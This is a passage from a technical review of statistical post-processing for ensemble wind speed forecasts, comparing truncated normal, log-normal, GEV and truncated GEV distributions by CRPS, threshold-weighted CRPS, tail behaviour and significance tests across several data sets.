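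Which one scores better then depends on how the wind behaves on calm days. If $H$ is the true distribution, issuing $F$ instead raises the average CRPS by $\int(F-H)^2$. For the example with $\mu=\sigma=1$ m/s, there are two cases:

- If the truncated GEV is the true distribution, the untruncated GEV is worse by 0.0053 m/s on average.
- If the censored GEV is the true distribution, so that 6.6% of the observations are exactly zero, the truncated GEV is worse than the untruncated one by 0.0039 m/s on average.

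Both differences are small, and fitting the parameters separately would probably make them smaller. But they show that a modest number of zero or near-zero readings can reverse the ranking.

Two other results fit this explanation. Baran and colleagues found that the truncated GEV's lower tail was slightly too light, as one would expect if calm days were more common than the model allowed. They also found rather small differences among the models when the forecast wind was high, where truncation hardly changes the GEV. Neither result is conclusive, because they did not report how often the stations recorded zero.

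The GEV's PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat, but this is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. An observation of zero or more can never have a PIT value below $G(0)$, so a forecast with a third of its probability below zero never produces a PIT value in the lowest third. For the histogram to be flat overall, other forecasts must have made the opposite error and produced too many low PIT values.

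The proof for censoring also implies a result that Baran and colleagues did not test. Keeping the fitted GEV coefficients and censoring each forecast at zero would have given a lower mean CRPS in the global test than either the GEV or the truncated GEV, with no probability on negative speeds. However, the censored forecasts would have given exactly zero wind a probability that averages 2.5% and sometimes reaches a third. That is reasonable at a station whose anemometer often reads zero, but hard to defend at one that almost never does.

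### The case for the truncated GEV

Baran and colleagues preferred the truncated GEV for the global data despite its slightly worse scores, because the GEV gives probability to negative wind speeds, which makes operational use problematic. This is reasonable, since users who receive a forecast with a 10% quantile of −0.4 m/s have to decide how to handle it and may do so differently. With the truncated GEV, every quantile and every simulated value is a possible wind speed. It also has an ordinary density, so the logarithmic score doesn't need the special treatment that a point mass at zero requires.

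In the short-range tests, the truncated GEV had the lowest mean CRPS on all three data sets, though its lead over the GEV was only 0.001 to 0.003 m/s and the two were fitted by different methods. The GEV gave negative values a mean probability of 0.33% or less, so for data of this kind truncation corrects only a small defect and could hardly have changed the scores much.

A later test was less favourable to the truncated GEV. Baran and Baran (2021), in *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation*, forecast the wind 100 m above the ground at three Hungarian wind farms, up to 48 hours ahead. Compared with the raw ensemble, the truncated GEV lowered the mean CRPS by 9.1%, the log-normal by 9.5% and the truncated normal by 10.3%. The test did not include the untruncated GEV, so it does not measure the effect of truncation, but it does show that removing the negative values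 is not enough to make the GEV the best of the three families.

The untruncated GEV is still used. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, mention the truncated version as a way to avoid negative speeds, but they implemented the GEV much as Lerch and Thorarinsdottir had. Their data were Dutch winter winds, averaging about 5 m/s in the training set. The formula for $G(0)$ gives a quick check of whether truncation matters. If $\mu/\sigma$ stays above 3 in nearly all forecasts, as it does for most moderate winds, truncating the GEV makes almost no difference.

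## The upper tail

On a windy day, truncating a GEV at zero makes almost no difference, so the GEV and the truncated GEV have the same kind of upper tail. This tail is very different from those of the truncated normal and the log-normal.

### How fast the probability falls

The table gives the factor that dominates the chance of exceeding a speed $y$ far above the centre of the forecast. It also lists which moments are finite, where the $k$-th moment is the average of $y^k$.

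| Distribution | Dominant factor | Finite moments |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | $e^{-(y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ | all |
| Log-normal | $e^{-(\log y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ | all |
| GEV, ξ > 0 | $[1+\xi(y-\mu)/\sigma]^{-1/\xi}$ | only $k<1/\xi$ |
| GEV, ξ = 0 | $e^{-(y-\mu)/\sigma}$ | all |
| GEV, ξ < 0 | as for ξ > 0, but zero above $\mu-\sigma/\xi$ | all |

Under the truncated normal, each extra 1 m/s divides the chance of exceeding a given speed by a larger number than the one before. Under a GEV with $\xi=0$, each extra 1 m/s divides it by about the same number. A GEV with positive $\xi$ has a power-law tail, so each doubling of the speed eventually divides the chance by $2^{1/\xi}$, which is about 1,000 for $\xi=0.1$ and about 10 for $\xi=0.3$. The log-normal tail falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law.

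Wind power rises with the cube of wind speed, so a GEV forecast of wind speed with $\xi\ge1/3$ implies infinite average power. Britto and Bean (2026), in *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation*, note that climate scientists usually keep $\xi$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and give infinite variance outside that range as the reason. This reason applies only to the upper limit, because a GEV with negative $\xi$ always has finite variance.

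### A windy day

Suppose the forecast has a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s, and a user wants to know the chance that the wind will exceed 20 m/s, which is gale force.

For the truncated normal, zero lies four standard deviations below the mean, so truncation has almost no effect and $\mu\approx10$, $\sigma\approx2.5$. The chance of exceeding 20 is $1-\Phi(4)\approx0.00003$, or 0.003%.

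For the log-normal, $\sigma=\sqrt{\log(1+6.25/100)}=0.246$ and $\mu=\log10-0.0303=2.272$. The chance is $1-\Phi\bigl((\log20-2.272)/0.246\bigr)=1-\Phi(2.94)\approx0.17\%$.

For the GEV with $\xi=0.1$, the variance formula gives $\sigma=0.25/\sqrt{\Gamma(0.8)-\Gamma(0.9)^2}=1.676$ and the mean formula gives $\mu=10-16.76\times0.0686=8.85$. Therefore

$$1-G(20)=1-\exp\Bigl\{-\Bigl[1+0.1\times\tfrac{20-8.85}{1.676}\Bigr]^{-10}\Bigr\}=1-\exp\bigl(-1.665^{-10}\bigr)\approx0.61\%.$$

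The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds and shapes with the same mean and standard deviation. The probabilities are in per cent.

| Forecast | Above 15 m/s | Above 20 m/s | Above 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 2.3 | 0.003 | 0.0000001 |
| Log-normal | 3.8 | 0.17 | 0.006 |
| GEV, ξ = −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| GEV, ξ = −0.1 | 3.8 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
| GEV, ξ = 0 | 4.2 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
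| GEV, ξ = 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| GEV, ξ = 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| GEV, ξ = 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

The highest and lowest probabilities of exceeding 15 m/s differ by a factor of less than two. At 20 m/s, the GEV with $\xi=0.1$ gives almost 200 times the truncated normal's probability. With $\xi=-0.2$, the GEV has an upper limit of 20.9 m/s, so it gives a storm of 25 m/s zero probability.

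Limiting behaviour can be a poor guide to exceedance probabilities at the speeds people care about. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, call one tail heavier than another if the ratio of the second's exceedance probability to the first's tends to zero. By this definition, the log-normal has a heavier tail than the GEV with $\xi=0$. Yet in the table it gives about half the GEV's chance of exceeding 20 m/s and a quarter of its chance of exceeding 25 m/s. On this day, the log-normal probability starts to fall more slowly than the GEV's only at about 59 m/s.

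The column for 20 m/s levels off at high $\xi$ because a longer tail with the same standard deviation requires a narrower middle. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay at 8.85 and 1.676 and only $\xi$ is wrong, the chance of exceeding 20 m/s is 0.13% for $\xi=0$, 0.61% for $\xi=0.1$ and 1.4% for $\xi=0.2$. An error of 0.1 in $\xi$ changes this probability by a factor of two to five.

### Estimating the shape from short records

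Errors of that size are common. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir estimated $\xi=-0.022$ from 3,104 days at Valkenburg, with a standard error of 0.014. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is −0.050 to 0.006, so more than eight years of data were not enough to determine whether gusts there have an upper limit. Standard errors are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, which suggests about 0.08 for 100 days and 0.14 for 30. Britto and Bean note that estimates of $\xi$ from small samples vary so much that they regularly fall outside practical bounds.

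With 100 days of data and a true shape of 0.1, it would not be unusual to estimate a shape anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.26. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are right, the chance of exceeding 20 m/s on the windy day ranges from 0.02% to 2.1% across those estimates. In a real fit, errors in $\sigma$ would probably narrow this range somewhat.

GEV estimates improve slowly as the record of yearly maxima grows. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* used a simulated atmosphere, which can supply as many years of data as needed. In the worst cases, the uncertainty in $\xi$ was 600% of the estimate with 50 maxima, 1,387% with 100, 45% with 300 and 21% with 1,000. The first two figures are so large partly because the estimates were close to zero. For flood levels, *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) found that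 GEV estimates needed at least about 60 years of data to resemble those from the full record.

Much of the variation in published estimates of the shape parameter $\xi$ may be noise. Britto and Bean cite an analysis of 15,137 rainfall records in which the estimates ran from −0.59 to 0.76. After a correction for record length, 99% of the underlying values seemed to lie between 0 and 0.23. They use such evidence to build a prior distribution that keeps $\xi$ within a plausible range. EMOS forecasters more often stabilise the estimate by pooling stations, which gives every station the same $\xi$.

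### The cost of a tail that is too heavy

Suppose the truncated normal is right for the windy day but a forecaster issues the GEV with $\xi=0.1$. Over 1,000 such days, the expected number with wind above 20 m/s is six according to the forecasts, but the true expected number is 0.03. A site manager who stops crane work whenever the chance exceeds 0.5% would stop it on all 1,000 days. If the GEV is right instead, a manager relying on the truncated normal would continue crane work on about six days with wind above 20 m/s.

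A distribution with a heavier tail can have a narrower central interval. With the windy day's mean and standard deviation, the central 80% interval is 6.4 m/s wide for the truncated normal and 5.6 m/s for the GEV with $\xi=0.1$. In practice, however, the fitted GEV may also have a larger standard deviation. In the German forecasts of Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, the GEV's 80% intervals averaged 4.6 m/s, against 4.0 m/s for the truncated normal, and were slightly too wide, containing 82.9% of the observations.

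For the same stations, Baran and colleagues report central 96% intervals 8.2 m/s wide for the GEV and 6.4 m/s wide for the truncated normal. The GEV intervals contained 94.8% of the observations and the truncated normal intervals 92.2%, so some of the extra width was justified at this level. In the Pacific Northwest and Hungarian data, where the fitted $\xi$ was negative, the two families' intervals were almost equally wide.

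### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that comparing forecasts only on stormy days favours those that exaggerate the risk of storms. Such comparisons seem natural because people ask after a storm whether the forecast gave warning.

Their simulation resembles the earlier one with the ideal and climatological forecasters, except that $\mu$ has variance 1/3 and the observation varies around it with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$, and the unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5. The table gives mean scores over 10,000 cases. The last two columns use the 95th percentile of the observations, 1.64, as the threshold.

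| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only cases above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst score over all cases but the best score on the extreme ones. A very high observation usually results partly from a high $\mu$ and partly from chance, which nobody can forecast. When the observation is 2, $\mu$ averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is centred 1.33 too low on average and the extremist's forecast 1.17 too high.

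If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the observation, a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing a density proportional to $w(y)$ times the true density, rather than the true density itself. An evaluator who scores only days with wind above 15 m/s therefore encourages a forecaster to announce a 100% chance of exceeding 15 m/s every day, even when the true chance is 2.3%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a false alarm does not worsen the forecaster's score, because the evaluator does not score the days on which it occurs.

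The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the tenth or so of quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict the current quarter less accurately than the quarter a year ahead.

Selecting days by the forecast is legitimate because the forecast is available before the outcome. For example, an evaluator can compare the families on all days when the ensemble mean was above 10 m/s, regardless of the wind speed later observed.

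### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Gneiting and Ranjan proposed another solution in 2011, the threshold-weighted CRPS:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,w(z)\,dz .$$

The usual weight is $w(z)=1$ for $z\ge r$ and 0 otherwise, so only the part of the integral above the threshold $r$ counts. The score stays proper because the weight depends on $z$ and not on the observation. Calm days still contribute. If the wind stays below $r$, the score is $\int_r^\infty(1-F(z))^2dz$, which penalises the probability that the forecast put above $r$. By the equivalence described earlier, the weighted score is the ordinary CRPS with the forecast and the observation both censored at $r$.

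As an example, take the earlier forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 4 and 12 m/s, and set $r=10$ m/s. If the observed speed is 7 m/s, the score is

$$\int_{10}^{12}\Bigl(\frac{12-z}{8}\Bigr)^2dz=\frac{8}{192}\approx0.04\ \text{m/s}.$$

If it is 11 m/s, the score is

$$\int_{10}^{11}\Bigl(\frac{z-4}{8}\Bigr)^2dz+\int_{11}^{12}\Bigl(\frac{12-z}{8}\Bigr)^2dz=\frac{127}{192}+\frac{1}{192}\approx0.67\ \text{m/s}.$$

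The table adds an alarmist forecast, spread evenly between 10 and 14 m/s, and a complacent one, spread between 7 and 9 m/s. The last column gives the average score over four days, three with 7 m/s and one with 11 m/s. All scores are in m/s.

| Forecast | Observed 7 m/s | Observed 11 m/s | Mean of four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 m/s | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Alarmist, 10 to 14 m/s | 1.33 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
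| Complacent, 7 to 9 m/s | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

On the windy day alone, the alarmist forecast scores best. Over all four days it is by far the worst.

### What the threshold-weighted CRPS cannot detect

With this weight, two forecasts that agree above $r$ get the same score even if they differ below it. A smooth weight, such as a normal distribution function centred at $r$, avoids this, and it did not change the ranking of Lerch and Thorarinsdottir's German forecasts.

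The score also depends very little on small probabilities. Suppose the GEV with $\xi=0.1$ is right for the windy day and $r$ is 20 m/s. If the wind reaches 21 m/s, the truncated normal scores 1.00 m/s and the GEV 0.99 m/s. On average over such days, issuing the truncated normal instead of the GEV raises the score by only about 0.00005 m/s, although it understates the chance of a gale almost 200-fold. The logarithmic scores at 21 m/s differ much more, with 11.5 for the truncated normal and 6.5 for the GEV. Published wind comparisons mostly use lower thresholds, near the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles of the observations, where there are more cases.

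When no observation exceeds the threshold, the forecast with less probability above it gets the better threshold-weighted score, even if the other forecast is correct. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with samples of 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. They compared a normal forecast with a better one, an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. As they raised the threshold, significance tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS favoured the better forecast less often and the normal more often. In their simulations, weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast.

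No score of this kind can establish whether a tail is a power law. Let $H$ be the true distribution, say a truncated normal, and issue the mixture $(1-\lambda)H+\lambda G$, where $G$ is a GEV with positive $\xi$. For any $\lambda>0$, the power law eventually dominates the mixture's tail. But the expected threshold-weighted CRPS rises by only

$$\lambda^2\int_r^\infty\bigl(G(z)-H(z)\bigr)^2dz,$$

which for $\lambda=0.001$ is a millionth of the cost of issuing $G$ itself. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, proved that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can come arbitrarily close to the best possible weighted CRPS, and Brehmer and Strokorb extended the result to every proper scoring rule. Raising the threshold to some other fixed value does not help, because the mixture can always use a smaller $\lambda$.

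An average score also does not show whether a tail is too light or too heavy. In an example by Taillardat and colleagues, the true tail is a power law with shape 0.1 and the best possible mean CRPS is 0.58. By their formula, halving the forecast's scale and shape raises it to 0.68, and so does multiplying both by about 1.6. To find the direction of the error, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*) check separately how often observations exceed a high threshold and by how much.

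## Comparisons on wind speed forecasts

Baran and colleagues tested the truncated normal, log-normal, GEV and truncated GEV on the same wind forecasts in four data sets. *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* had already compared the first three families on three of these sets, each covering one region. On the fourth set, which is much larger, the ranking in the upper tail changed.

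### The four data sets

| | Pacific Northwest | Hungary | Germany | Europe and Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | University of Washington, 8 members | Hungarian weather service, 11 members | ECMWF, 50 members | ECMWF, 50 members |
| Quantity | 12-hour maximum | speed at one time | daily maximum | daily maximum |
| Lead time | 48 hours | 42 hours | 24 hours | 1 to 15 days |
| Stations | 101 | 10 | 228 | 1,059 |
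| Test period | 2008 | May 2012 to March 2013 | May 2010 to April 2011 | May 2014 to June 2018 |
| Forecast cases | 27,481 | 3,150 | 83,220 | 1,596,972 per lead time |
| Training | 30 days, pooled | 43 days, pooled | 20 days, pooled | 100 days, each station separately |

The choice of training windows may have slightly favoured one family or another. In the Pacific Northwest, the researchers used a 30-day window, the length at which the GEV had its lowest mean CRPS, and judged it reasonable for the other two families. In Hungary they kept 43 days, which an earlier study had found best for the truncated normal. In Lerch and Thorarinsdottir's tests on the German data, changing the window altered the scores by less than 1%, but the families also differ by only about 1%.

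### Scores on the three regional data sets

The table gives the scores in m/s. The central intervals have the coverage that a calibrated ensemble of the same size would have, which is $(K-1)/(K+1)$ for $K$ members. This is 77.8% in the Pacific Northwest, 83.3% in Hungary and 96.1% in Germany. The last three columns give the threshold-weighted CRPS for thresholds near the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles of the observations. The thresholds are 9, 10.5 and 14 m/s in the Pacific Northwest, 6, 7 and 9 m/s in Hungary, and 10, 12 and 15 m/s in Germany.

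| Data and forecast | CRPS | Coverage (%) | Width | twCRPS, 90th | twCRPS, 95th | twCRPS, 98th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pacific Northwest** | | | | | | |
| Truncated normal | 1.114 | 78.65 | 4.67 | 0.150 | 0.074 | 0.010 |
| Log-normal | 1.114 | 77.29 | 4.69 | 0.149 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| GEV | 1.100 | 77.20 | 4.69 | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| Truncated GEV | 1.099 | 76.69 | 4.62 | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.010 |
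| Raw ensemble | 1.353 | 45.24 | 2.53 | 0.175 | 0.085 | 0.011 |
| **Hungary** | | | | | | |
| Truncated normal | 0.738 | 83.59 | 3.53 | 0.102 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| Log-normal | 0.741 | 80.44 | 3.57 | 0.102 | 0.054 | 0.011 |
| GEV | 0.737 | 81.21 | 3.54 | 0.098 | 0.052 | 0.011 |
| Truncated GEV | 0.736 | 82.13 | 3.53 | 0.099 | 0.052 | 0.011 |
| Raw ensemble | 0.803 | 68.22 | 2.88 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
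| **Germany** | | | | | | |
| Truncated normal | 1.045 | 92.19 | 6.39 | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0.042 |
| Log-normal | 1.037 | 93.16 | 6.91 | 0.198 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| GEV | 1.034 | 94.84 | 8.22 | 0.195 | 0.106 | 0.041 |
| Truncated GEV | 1.031 | 92.89 | 7.37 | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.041 |
| Raw ensemble | 1.263 | 45.00 | 1.80 | 0.211 | 0.113 | 0.043 |

Post-processing lowered the mean CRPS 12 to 16 times as much as the choice of family did. In Germany, the truncated normal scored worst of the four but was still 0.218 m/s better than the raw ensemble, and the best family was 0.014 m/s better than the truncated normal. The corresponding gains were 0.239 and 0.015 m/s in the Pacific Northwest, and 0.062 and 0.005 m/s in Hungary.

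For strong winds, however, the raw ensemble was hard to beat. Above 12 m/s in Germany, the truncated normal improved on it by 0.003 m/s, and the truncated GEV improved on the truncated normal by a further 0.004 m/s. But the raw ensemble did not forecast strong winds especially well. In the Pacific Northwest, a forecast made from the previous 30 days of observations scored slightly better than the raw ensemble above every threshold.

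Subtracting the threshold-weighted CRPS from the full CRPS leaves the part of the score that comes from below the threshold, which shows where a family's lead arises:

| Lead of the GEV over the truncated normal (m/s) | All speeds | Above the 90th percentile | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Hungary | 0.001 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Germany | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

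In Germany, the region above 10 m/s accounts for about a fifth of the truncated normal's CRPS and nearly half of the GEV's lead. In Hungary, the GEV was better only in the upper part, though the Hungarian figures are rough because the scores are rounded to 0.001 m/s.

The families hardly differ as point forecasts. In Germany, the mean absolute error of the median was 1.385 m/s for the truncated GEV and 1.388 m/s for the truncated normal, with the other two in between. The choice of family changes the shape of the distribution around a nearly identical centre.

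Differences this small are typical. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) reports generally minor differences between families for wind speed, and similarly minor differences for gusts between truncated logistic, truncated normal and truncated GEV distributions. Many researchers therefore pick one family. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026), for example, lists all four families and uses the truncated normal.

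### Calm days, windy days and windy stations

Baran and colleagues also sorted the forecasts by ensemble mean. The next table gives the percentage reduction in mean CRPS relative to the truncated normal for the calmest tenth of forecasts, the middle 80% and the windiest tenth.

| Data and forecast | Calmest tenth | Middle | Windiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest, log-normal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
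| Pacific Northwest, GEV | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Pacific Northwest, truncated GEV | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Hungary, log-normal | −3.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Hungary, GEV | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Hungary, truncated GEV | 0.8 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Germany, log-normal | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Germany, GEV | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Germany, truncated GEV | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The GEV and the truncated GEV gain most on the calmest and windiest days and little on the days in between. A heavy upper tail is unlikely to explain the gain on the calmest days. It is also a doubtful explanation on the windiest days, because in the Pacific Northwest and Hungary the fitted shape parameter was negative in every forecast, so the GEV had an upper limit. A GEV with a mildly negative shape can still give moderately strong winds more probability than the truncated normal does, but so does the log-normal, which gained almost nothing on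 windy days.

The rule for the spread is a more likely explanation, although no study has isolated its effect. Only the two GEV models widen as the ensemble mean rises, so with one set of coefficients for a whole region they are narrower on calm days and wider on windy ones. If forecast errors grow with the wind, this should improve forecasts at low and high wind speeds and matter little in between, as the table suggests.

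The results at individual stations fit this explanation too. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir plotted the scores of the 228 German stations against each station's average wind speed and found that the GEV's improvement came mainly from the windy stations. The GEV also beat the truncated normal for wind speeds above every threshold from 10 to 20 m/s, with the largest relative gains near 14 m/s.

Their study also covers forecasts two and three days ahead. They used a 30-day window and central 80% intervals. Scores and widths are in m/s.

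| Days ahead and forecast | CRPS | Coverage (%) | Width | twCRPS, 10 m/s | twCRPS, 12 m/s | twCRPS, 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, truncated normal | 1.05 | 80.4 | 4.0 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.042 |
| 1, GEV | 1.04 | 82.9 | 4.6 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.041 |
| 2, truncated normal | 1.07 | 80.5 | 4.1 | 0.202 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| 2, GEV | 1.06 | 82.5 | 4.7 | 0.198 | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| 3, truncated normal | 1.10 | 80.4 | 4.3 | 0.204 | 0.112 | 0.043 |
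| 3, GEV | 1.09 | 82.3 | 4.8 | 0.200 | 0.109 | 0.041 |

The GEV's advantage in the CRPS stayed at about 0.01 m/s, while its advantage for wind speeds above 10 and 12 m/s shrank slightly after the first day. The raw ensemble scored 1.26 m/s one day ahead and 1.22 m/s at both longer lead times. Its members spread out as lead time increased, which evidently improved the score by more than the loss of accuracy worsened it.

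### What the PIT histograms show

Baran and colleagues found a different pattern in each region:

- In the Pacific Northwest, the truncated normal and log-normal histograms were slightly humped and biased, and those of the GEV and truncated GEV were almost perfectly flat.
- In Hungary, the truncated GEV was the flattest and the other three were slightly humped and biased.
- In Germany, the tails of the truncated normal were slightly too light and the GEV was slightly too wide. The log-normal and the truncated GEV were closest to flat.

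For the German forecasts, the truncated normal's 80% interval had nearly perfect coverage, but its tails were too thin. Of the observations, 7.8% fell outside its 96% interval, twice the nominal 3.9%.

The GEV's 80% interval was slightly too wide, but its 96% interval was slightly too narrow, with 5.2% of the observations falling outside it instead of the expected 4%. The GEV therefore overstated the chance of a moderately large error and slightly understated the chance of a very large one. The results for the two intervals come from fits with different training windows, which could explain a small part of the contrast.

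Formal tests of flatness are of limited use with tens of thousands of cases, because they can detect even trivial deviations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distribution functions, rejected flatness for every model in Germany and the Pacific Northwest. In the smaller Hungarian set, it clearly rejected the log-normal but not the truncated normal (p = 0.13) or the GEV (p = 0.07).

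The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent cases, but forecasts for neighbouring stations and days are dependent. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* applied a test that allows for dependence to random samples of 2,500 cases. This test rejected the truncated normal and the log-normal in every sample from all three regions, including Hungary, so the conclusion about the truncated normal there depends on the test used.

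*Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* reports that, of the truncated normal and the log-normal, one predicts too much strong wind in the Pacific Northwest and the other too much light wind. Its results section and conclusions contradict each other on which distribution does which.

### Overlapping confidence intervals and paired tests

In Germany, the 95% confidence interval for the mean CRPS is 0.974 to 1.125 m/s for the truncated normal and 0.962 to 1.112 m/s for the truncated GEV. The intervals for all four families overlap almost completely in every region, but this overlap doesn't show that the families are equally good.

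Baran and colleagues obtained the intervals by resampling blocks of consecutive forecast cases 2,000 times and recomputing the mean score. The intervals show how much a model's mean score would change if the year's weather had been different. A stormy month raises all the models' scores together, so most of this variation is unrelated to which model is better.

The variance of the difference between two mean scores $A$ and $B$ is

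$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\rho\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(A)\,\mathrm{Var}(B)},$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation. The German intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.038 m/s for each mean. If the two means were independent, the gap of 0.014 m/s would be only a quarter of its own standard deviation, 0.054 m/s. With a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the gap would be 0.0054 m/s, and the gap would be 2.6 times as large as that. Such a high correlation is plausible, because the models receive the same ensemble, face the same observations and issue similar distributions.

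In Germany and the Pacific Northwest, the interval for the raw ensemble lies entirely above those of all four post-processed forecasts. In Hungary, with only 3,150 cases, the raw and post-processed intervals overlap. Scores at the highest thresholds are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Above 15 m/s in Germany, the truncated normal's score of 0.042 has an interval from 0.024 to 0.062, so a few storms largely determine it.

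A paired test works on the differences directly. For each case $i$, subtract one model's score from the other's to get $d_i$, then calculate

$$t=\sqrt N\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the $N$ differences and $\hat\sigma$ estimates their standard deviation, allowing for correlation over time. If the two models are equally good, $t$ is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. This is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Besher and colleagues call the standard method for comparing two forecasts.

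*Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* uses a paired test on the three regional data sets to compare a mixture of the truncated normal and log-normal with each family alone. The test can detect very small differences. In Germany, one version of the mixture had a mean CRPS only 0.003 m/s below that of the log-normal, and the test statistic $t$ was −11.4.

That value probably overstates the evidence. The formula corrects for correlation over time only at lags shorter than the forecast horizon, so it makes no correction for a one-day forecast, and it ignores the correlation between stations that share the same weather. In the extreme case where all 228 stations had the same score difference each day, the data would contain 365 independent cases rather than 83,220, and the statistic would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{228}\approx15$, to −0.8. The correct value lies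 somewhere between the two.

Two papers account for the weather shared between locations in different ways. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) averages the score differences over all locations before calculating the test statistic, then reports confidence bands for the difference. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* draws 50 consecutive days at random, keeps all the stations for those days together, and repeats this 10,000 times to see how often one model scores better than the other.

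The GEV and truncated GEV lead the truncated normal in all three regions, so their advantage may well be real, but no paired test on the regional data has confirmed it. The two studies that ran such tests did not include the GEV, and Baran and colleagues gave regional intervals only for each model's own score.

### The global test

For the 1,059 stations in Europe and Asia, Baran and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the improvement over the truncated normal, so the comparison is paired. All four families beat the raw ensemble by a wide margin at every lead time. They also beat a forecast made from each station's previous 100 days of observations, but that advantage shrank with lead time and disappeared after day 11.

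The GEV had the best mean CRPS at every lead time. The truncated GEV came second and was significantly better than the truncated normal at almost all lead times. The log-normal was the worst of the four, although the gap narrowed as the lead time grew.

The order was different above this data set's high thresholds of 6, 7 and 9 m/s. From day 4 onwards, the truncated normal had the best threshold-weighted CRPS at all three, and the log-normal scored much worse than the others.

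After day 3, the GEV had a better total CRPS but did worse on the part above 6 m/s. The total is the sum of the parts above and below that speed, so the GEV's entire lead came from speeds below 6 m/s. This fits the earlier finding that the untruncated GEV, which gives negative speeds an average probability of 2.5%, behaves under the CRPS almost like a forecast that gives calm a positive probability.

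The intervals were generally too narrow. The truncated normal, log-normal and truncated GEV all had coverage slightly below 90%, against a stated level of 96%, and the GEV came closest to 96%. The log-normal had the widest intervals of the four but no better coverage than the truncated normal, which had the narrowest. Wider intervals without better coverage are a sign of misplaced probability, and the log-normal's PIT histograms were also the furthest from flat.

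### Why the ranking changed above the high thresholds

Baran and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so what follows is inference. The forecast quantity is unlikely to be the cause, because it was the daily maximum, as in Germany. The fitting method is also an unlikely cause. It changed from maximum likelihood to minimum CRPS for the GEV, but the truncated GEV was fitted by minimum CRPS in all four tests and also lost its upper-tail lead.

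The most likely cause is the change from pooled to separate fits. Suppose half the stations in a region are sheltered, with normal forecast errors of standard deviation 1 m/s, and the other half are exposed, with normal errors of standard deviation 3 m/s. The pooled errors have a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ m/s, and 1.3% of them are more than three times that size, against 0.27% for a normal distribution. The pooled errors therefore have heavy tails, although the errors at each station are normal.

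In a pooled fit, a family with a heavier tail can account for some of this mixture. The GEV can account for more of it, because its spread rule widens the distribution at higher forecast wind speeds, which exposed stations tend to have. Fitting each station separately gives it its own spread, which removes the truncated normal's disadvantage. This would also explain why the GEV's gains in Germany came mainly from windy stations.

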